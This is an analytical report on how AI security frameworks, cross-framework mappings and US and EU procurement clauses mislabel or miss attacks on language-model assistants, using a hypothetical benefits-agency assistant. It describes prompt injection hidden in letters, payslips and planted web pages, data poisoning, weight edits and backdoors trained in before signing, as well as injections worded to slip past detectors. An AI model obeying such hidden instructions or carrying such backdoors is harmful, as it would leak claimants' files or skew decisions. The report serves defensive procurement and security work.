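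TrustAtlas' *LLM04* turns OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry into questions for suppliers. It includes poisoned retrieval collections in its description of the risk, but it judges suppliers on where their training data came from, what they disclose about that data, and how secure their fine-tuning is. A supplier could do well on all three even if anyone could add a page to the bank's help collection. The broad definition is fine, but the controls cover only part of it.

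OWASP has encouraged this kind of use too. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) says it will help organisations find which controls address a given risk, look for gaps in coverage and build compliance programmes. That makes it hard for OWASP to answer every criticism by saying that its list is only for awareness.

A code's meaning can also change between editions. "LLM04" stood for denial of service in the 2023 edition, data and model poisoning in 2025, and supply chain in 2026. A supplier who receives a questionnaire about LLM04 with no year could answer about any of the three. Eric found that on 5 August 2026 OWASP's main page for the list still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site. The page had not changed a week later. Respan sensibly advises recording the edition with every finding and marking categories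 that nobody tested as untested, not as passes.

Some wrong codes do much less harm than others. Eric found that the advice for six of the ten risks relies on the same few measures: least privilege, checking permissions outside the model, and checking the model's output before other software uses it. The six include prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency, so a bank that confused these three would probably still adopt useful defences. Defences against supply chain and poisoning risks rely instead on knowing where models and data came from, so confusing either risk with prompt injection would do more harm.

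The entry on excessive agency is the safest one for a confused reader to use, because it applies whatever made the model misbehave. It rose from sixth place to third in 2026. Respan summarises its advice as giving each operation only the access it needs and having ordinary software check every sensitive action before it happens. But like other limits on access, these measures would not stop an assistant from repeating the false hotline number.

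### What mappings between frameworks lose

Since no framework covers everything, several organisations publish tables that link one to another. Invicti reports that the 2026 Top 10 has an appendix linking its ten risks to nine other frameworks, each in a fixed version so that later changes do not break the links. The nine include ATLAS and NIST's Generative AI Profile, but not NIST's attack taxonomy, ETSI EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090. A bank therefore can't use the appendix to match LLM01 to NIST's separate identifiers for attacks by users and attacks by third parties, although that link would be the most useful.

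OWASP's crosswalk is much larger. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. That makes 1,275 possible pairs of vulnerability and framework, even before counting individual controls, and few users will check more than a handful.

A link in a mapping table can mean that two entries are the same, that one contains the other, that they overlap, or that a control helps a little. If the table doesn't record which, people can draw false conclusions by following one link after another. For example, OWASP files jailbreaking under LLM01, and a mapping can reasonably connect LLM01 to indirect prompt injection in ATLAS. Someone who follows both links could then classify a customer's jailbreak as indirect prompt injection, which by definition comes from someone other than the customer.

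*LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* shows how loose the links can become. It connects whole groups of threats to several frameworks and states that it derived some of the finer links from keywords. The group for images, documents and files is linked to prompt injection and indirect injection, but also to phishing, deepfake creation and C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from. These links are reasonable for the group as a whole but poor guidance for any single threat in it. If an applicant hides an instruction in a payslip, a reliable record of where the file came from won't stop the loan assistant from obeying it.

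Mappings also tend to leave out who must act, so a correct link may lead the bank to a control that only its model provider can apply. Before relying on a mapping, the bank could follow the codes from one attack, such as the page with the false hotline, to a control. It could then plant a similar page in a test copy of the system and see whether the control catches it.

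## Purchasing requirements that a compromised system could pass

Buyers could close some of the gaps themselves by requiring evidence in their contracts that no law or published framework calls for. But if a contract term addresses the wrong attack, a supplier can meet it in full and still deliver a compromised system.

Suppose a US federal agency that pays benefits buys an AI assistant to read claimants' letters, look up their case files and draft replies. The software company it hires, the prime contractor, builds the assistant on another developer's language model.

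### The new US contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had adopted a standard clause for buying large language models. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets officials use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and officials can also add it to existing contracts.

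The clause is mainly meant to protect government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says it covers chatbots, agents and similar products that process such data. Contractors show compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting their own checks. These records show what companies promised and how carefully they chose each other, but they would not reveal whether a model's weights had been edited.

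The clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in the consultation, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for confidentiality, because a company that never receives a case file cannot leak it, but it works less well for attacks on the model itself. If the prime contractor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never sees a claimant's letter, but poisoned data in the model's training set still affects the assistant. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, but the developer may not count as a subcontractor.

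Contractors also have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its output less truthful. The secret change to Grok's instructions would probably have qualified. The requirement doesn't cover a backdoor that was already in the model on delivery, because that isn't a change, and a contractor can't report an edit to the weights that it hasn't noticed.

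The most useful term for security is the government's right to run its own automated tests. These can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to let the benefits agency test its assistant with letters containing hidden instructions. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a March draft that has since been superseded, let the government keep its test material secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from training a model to pass the test, but it also makes failures harder to fix.

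When GSA consulted on a revised draft in June, it asked whether the text dealt adequately with model changes that "covertly affect" government data, outputs or decisions, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contract term based on that phrase would cover poisoning, weight editing and backdoors without anyone having to choose between those names. It would not cover prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged.

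The March draft also tried to reduce risk by allowing only "American AI systems", a term it took from a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum. But American models are trained on web pages that anyone in the world can write, and anyone can download an American open model, edit it and republish it. A supplier's ownership may be a good reason to distrust it, but is weak evidence about whether a particular model file is safe. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed GSA's later move to screen foreign ownership according to risk.

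### Attack names in US defence law

Section 1512 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security policy for all the AI it uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. A buyer who drew up requirements from that summary would ask about jailbreaks but might never ask about indirect prompt injection. The summary does not name every element of the policy, so buyers should work from the statute itself.

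Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* quotes the risks that the framework must cover. "Data poisoning risks" appear under supply chains, next to counterfeit parts, while "adversarial tampering" is a separate item. The grouping is defensible because poisoned pre-training data reaches a buyer through its suppliers. But the department might also fine-tune a purchased model on its own maintenance reports, and an employee could plant bad examples there. If the framework gave suppliers every duty concerning poisoning, nobody would have to check those reports.

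Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* explains that once the framework exists, the department must write it into its purchasing rules and into CMMC, its programme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. Contractors and assessors will then work from the framework, so its definitions will matter more in practice than the short phrases in the act.

Other parts of the act cover the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that agencies hosting publicly available models in classified environments will need policies on testing. It quotes nine qualities to test, from performance and fairness to lawfulness and trustworthiness. The list doesn't name resistance to attack, although an agency could reasonably test it under "safety". The act also calls for model contract terms for the intelligence agencies, which would be a good place to be more specific.

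### The EU's blank annexes

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public authorities a template for buying AI. They are a working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding and mentions a second template for systems that are not high-risk.

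Article 8 of the high-risk template covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves all the substantive requirements to two annexes. Sanchez-Graells reports in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that one annex is blank and the other almost blank, and calls the article "an empty shell". The commentary accompanying the clauses adds little.

Leaving the annexes open can be defended, because the Commission cannot know whether a city is buying a system to sort job applications or one to assess benefit claims, and these need different protection. Blank annexes also can't mislead anyone about which attacks matter. But a busy authority could sign the template without filling in the annexes, and then almost any system would meet the contract's cybersecurity terms.

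### Four demands and the attacks that pass them

Buyers who do write requirements may ask for evidence that sounds reassuring. The table lists four typical demands and an attack that could get past each.

| Demand | Attack that passes | Evidence the buyer holds | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of where the training data came from | An edit to the finished weights | Accurate records of a clean dataset | Huynh and Hardouin made such an edit; its sale to a buyer is hypothetical |
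| A bill of materials or a signed model | A backdoor learned before signing | A correct list of parts and a valid signature | Researchers have planted such backdoors in experiments; the sale is hypothetical |
| A red-team report on jailbreaks | A letter with hidden instructions | A truthful report of high refusal rates | Fomin and Biswas measured this gap in detectors; extending it to whole products is reasoning |
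| A statement that the product blocks prompt injection | An injection worded like an ordinary request | The statement, perhaps with a detection rate | Fomin documented this for a detector sold for the purpose |

The new GSA clause gives some weight to openness about training data. It defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose weights, code and datasets are all public. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign control down to the developers of these models, but this exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. Public datasets let outsiders look for poisoned data. However, someone could republish a fully open model with edited weights alongside the original code and data, and the copy would still appear to fit the definition.

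A bill of materials for an AI product lists its parts, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, preferably with a version and hash for each. Like provenance records, it helps trace a poisoned dataset once someone has discovered the poison, but until then the dataset looks like any other entry. The list may also omit parts outside the model that affect the assistant's answers, so the benefits agency should check that it includes the system prompt, the template that arranges messages and the documents the assistant searches.

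A red-team report describes what happened when testers attacked a system. Many testers pose as users who want forbidden content, which is an important test for a public chatbot. The benefits agency is at greater risk from an attack contained in a claimant's letter. Its caseworkers already have permission to open case files, so they have little reason to trick the assistant into revealing one.

Government buyers also have to decide which restrictions they want a model to keep, because a demand for "resistance to jailbreaks" means little until they have listed the requests that the model should refuse. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system could not refuse a lawful request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". A caseworker who reworded a request to get past such a refusal would have bypassed a restriction that the contract prohibited. Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft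 kept this rule. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) treats it as still in the draft, while *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) counts it among the terms that GSA removed.

A statement that a product "blocks prompt injection" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify whether the attacker is a user or a stranger, or what the product has to do. A supplier might count an attack as blocked if the software flagged the hostile letter in a log, even though the assistant had already sent the case file to someone else.

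Similar questions apply to the outside audits that six AI companies agreed to in December 2026 under a White House accord. An audit of how a developer trains and guards its models could help the agency, but it might not cover the tools the prime contractor added or the documents the agency supplies. Before accepting an audit as evidence, the agency should ask which attacks the auditor tried, what access the auditor had and which version of the system the audit covered.

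### Who pays when the paperwork was accurate

If a contractor's provenance records, signature or red-team report were accurate, the contractor met that particular requirement. The agency would then probably bear the loss from an attack unless another contract term covered it. This conclusion is based on the wording of the requirements, but a court would look at the whole contract.

A general duty to safeguard government data could help the agency if a hidden instruction made the assistant leak case files. It would be harder to apply if a backdoor made the assistant recommend rejecting valid claims, because nobody would have stolen or lost any data. The agency would need a separate promise about the model's integrity.

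If the contractor stated that its product blocks prompt injection, however, the agency could argue after a successful injection that the statement was false. The contractor could reply that it never promised to stop every attack, and the dispute would be hard to settle if the contract specified no test. The same statement in a supplier questionnaire would be easier to enforce if the contract incorporated the answers.

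Even when the contractor is at fault, the agency may recover only part of its costs. Will reported that if the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap does not settle who compensates claimants for wrong decisions. The March draft made contractors liable for decommissioning costs only if they had broken its rules on truthful and politically neutral output, so a contractor might have owed none of these costs if its contract ended because of a backdoor.

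A contractor could bear losses it had little chance of preventing. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. But the developer of the underlying model may not have signed the clause and may offer the contractor only its standard terms. Ramsden and Loring warned that this mismatch in the June draft would leave prime contractors with risks they did not fully control.

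### Two clauses rewritten

A clause can avoid wrong labels by describing the attacker's access, the part of the system to protect and the evidence required. Two GSA terms follow, with possible replacements. The first comes from the superseded March draft and the second from Will's description of the clause now in force.

| Existing wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|
| The contractor must use "reasonable technical, administrative, physical, and organizational safeguards to protect Government Data" against loss, alteration and unauthorised disclosure. | Assume that an outsider can put any text into a letter, web page or other document that the system reads. While the model has access to that text, the system must be unable to open any case file except the one the agency has assigned to the task, or to send data to an address the agency has not approved. Before launch, and after any change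 to tools or permissions, the contractor must replace the model with a script that attempts every kind of forbidden action. The contractor must give the agency the full log. |
| The contractor must report within seven days any "material change that materially increases" output bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes output less truthful. | Assume that an attacker can alter any stored file that affects the system's answers, including the weights, message template and system prompt. The contractor must check the original developer's signature on the weights, record a hash of every such file when the agency accepts the system, and compare the hashes each time the system starts. The system must not run an altered file without the agency's approval. The contractor must give the agency the logs and demonstrate that the system refuses to start when one file has changed. The seven-day duty to report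 changes still applies. |

Neither replacement clause names an attack. If the agency mislabelled a hostile letter as data poisoning, the first clause would still limit what the letter could do. It would also help if a backdoor made the model try to send case files to a stranger, because the software would block the address whatever had caused the attempt. The second clause would expose an edit made on the contractor's server, and would expose a substituted model if the original developer had signed the original weights.

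Each clause still has gaps. The first does not stop a letter from distorting the assistant's summary of a case, so a caseworker would still need to read the original letter before deciding. The second cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer trained into the model before signing it. Because the specific clauses cover only the risks their drafters thought of, the agency should also keep the broad duty to protect government data.

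The March draft also required any system that searched for documents before answering to identify its sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts. After an attack, that would help an agency trace a false phone number to a planted page, even if nobody had yet classified the attack.

The draft also specified what an incident report should contain, including the nature of the incident, the data affected and the steps taken to fix it. It would be useful to include where the hostile text or altered file entered the system. The draft required contractors to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after an incident. But tracing a planted memory to the letter it came from may require logs from months earlier, so the contract should set how long the contractor keeps its routine records.

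A European authority could put similar wording in the blank annexes of the Commission's template, but it would have to adapt the tests to its own system. For example, a system that ranks job applicants may have no tool for sending data, so the first clause would instead need to protect the scores from instructions hidden in a CV.

### The price of better evidence

The new clauses are several times as long as the originals, and somebody has to prepare the approved addresses, run the tests and read the logs. A small contractor may struggle to do this for every customer. In its comments on GSA's June draft, PSC asked GSA to phase in the requirements and called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. PSC speaks for companies that would have to pay for compliance, but its objection about open models is reasonable. A developer that published its weights for free may have no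 contract with the agency and no reason to answer its questions. The prime contractor would have to do the checks itself or choose another model.

An agency that rents access to a closed model cannot inspect the weights or calculate their hash. It could ask the developer for signed logs of the file checks, or have an auditor with access to the files confirm the checks. Both are weaker than checking the file directly, since the agency has to trust someone else's account. The agency can still run the tool test itself if its contractor controls the tools, because that test doesn't require the weights.

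Frequent updates add to the work because each new version of a model has a new hash and may respond differently to the same letter. Under GSA's March draft, contractors would have to make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model before withdrawing the old one, at least 30 days ahead for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An overlap like this would give the agency time to repeat its tests, but the contractor might have to run two models at once and would probably include the expense in its price.

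Suppliers cannot provide some evidence, such as proof that a large language model contains no hidden trigger. If a contract requires them to guarantee this anyway, a careful supplier may decline to bid while a careless one signs. The agency would do better to ask how the supplier searched for triggers, and to limit the damage from any the search missed.

Congress requires the Department of Defense to weigh costs against benefits when it tailors security requirements, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The benefits agency could do the same. An assistant that can open case files and send email needs the full set of tests. One that only answers questions using public web pages has no private records to leak, so the agency could skip the leak test and spend the money on checking that those pages are accurate.
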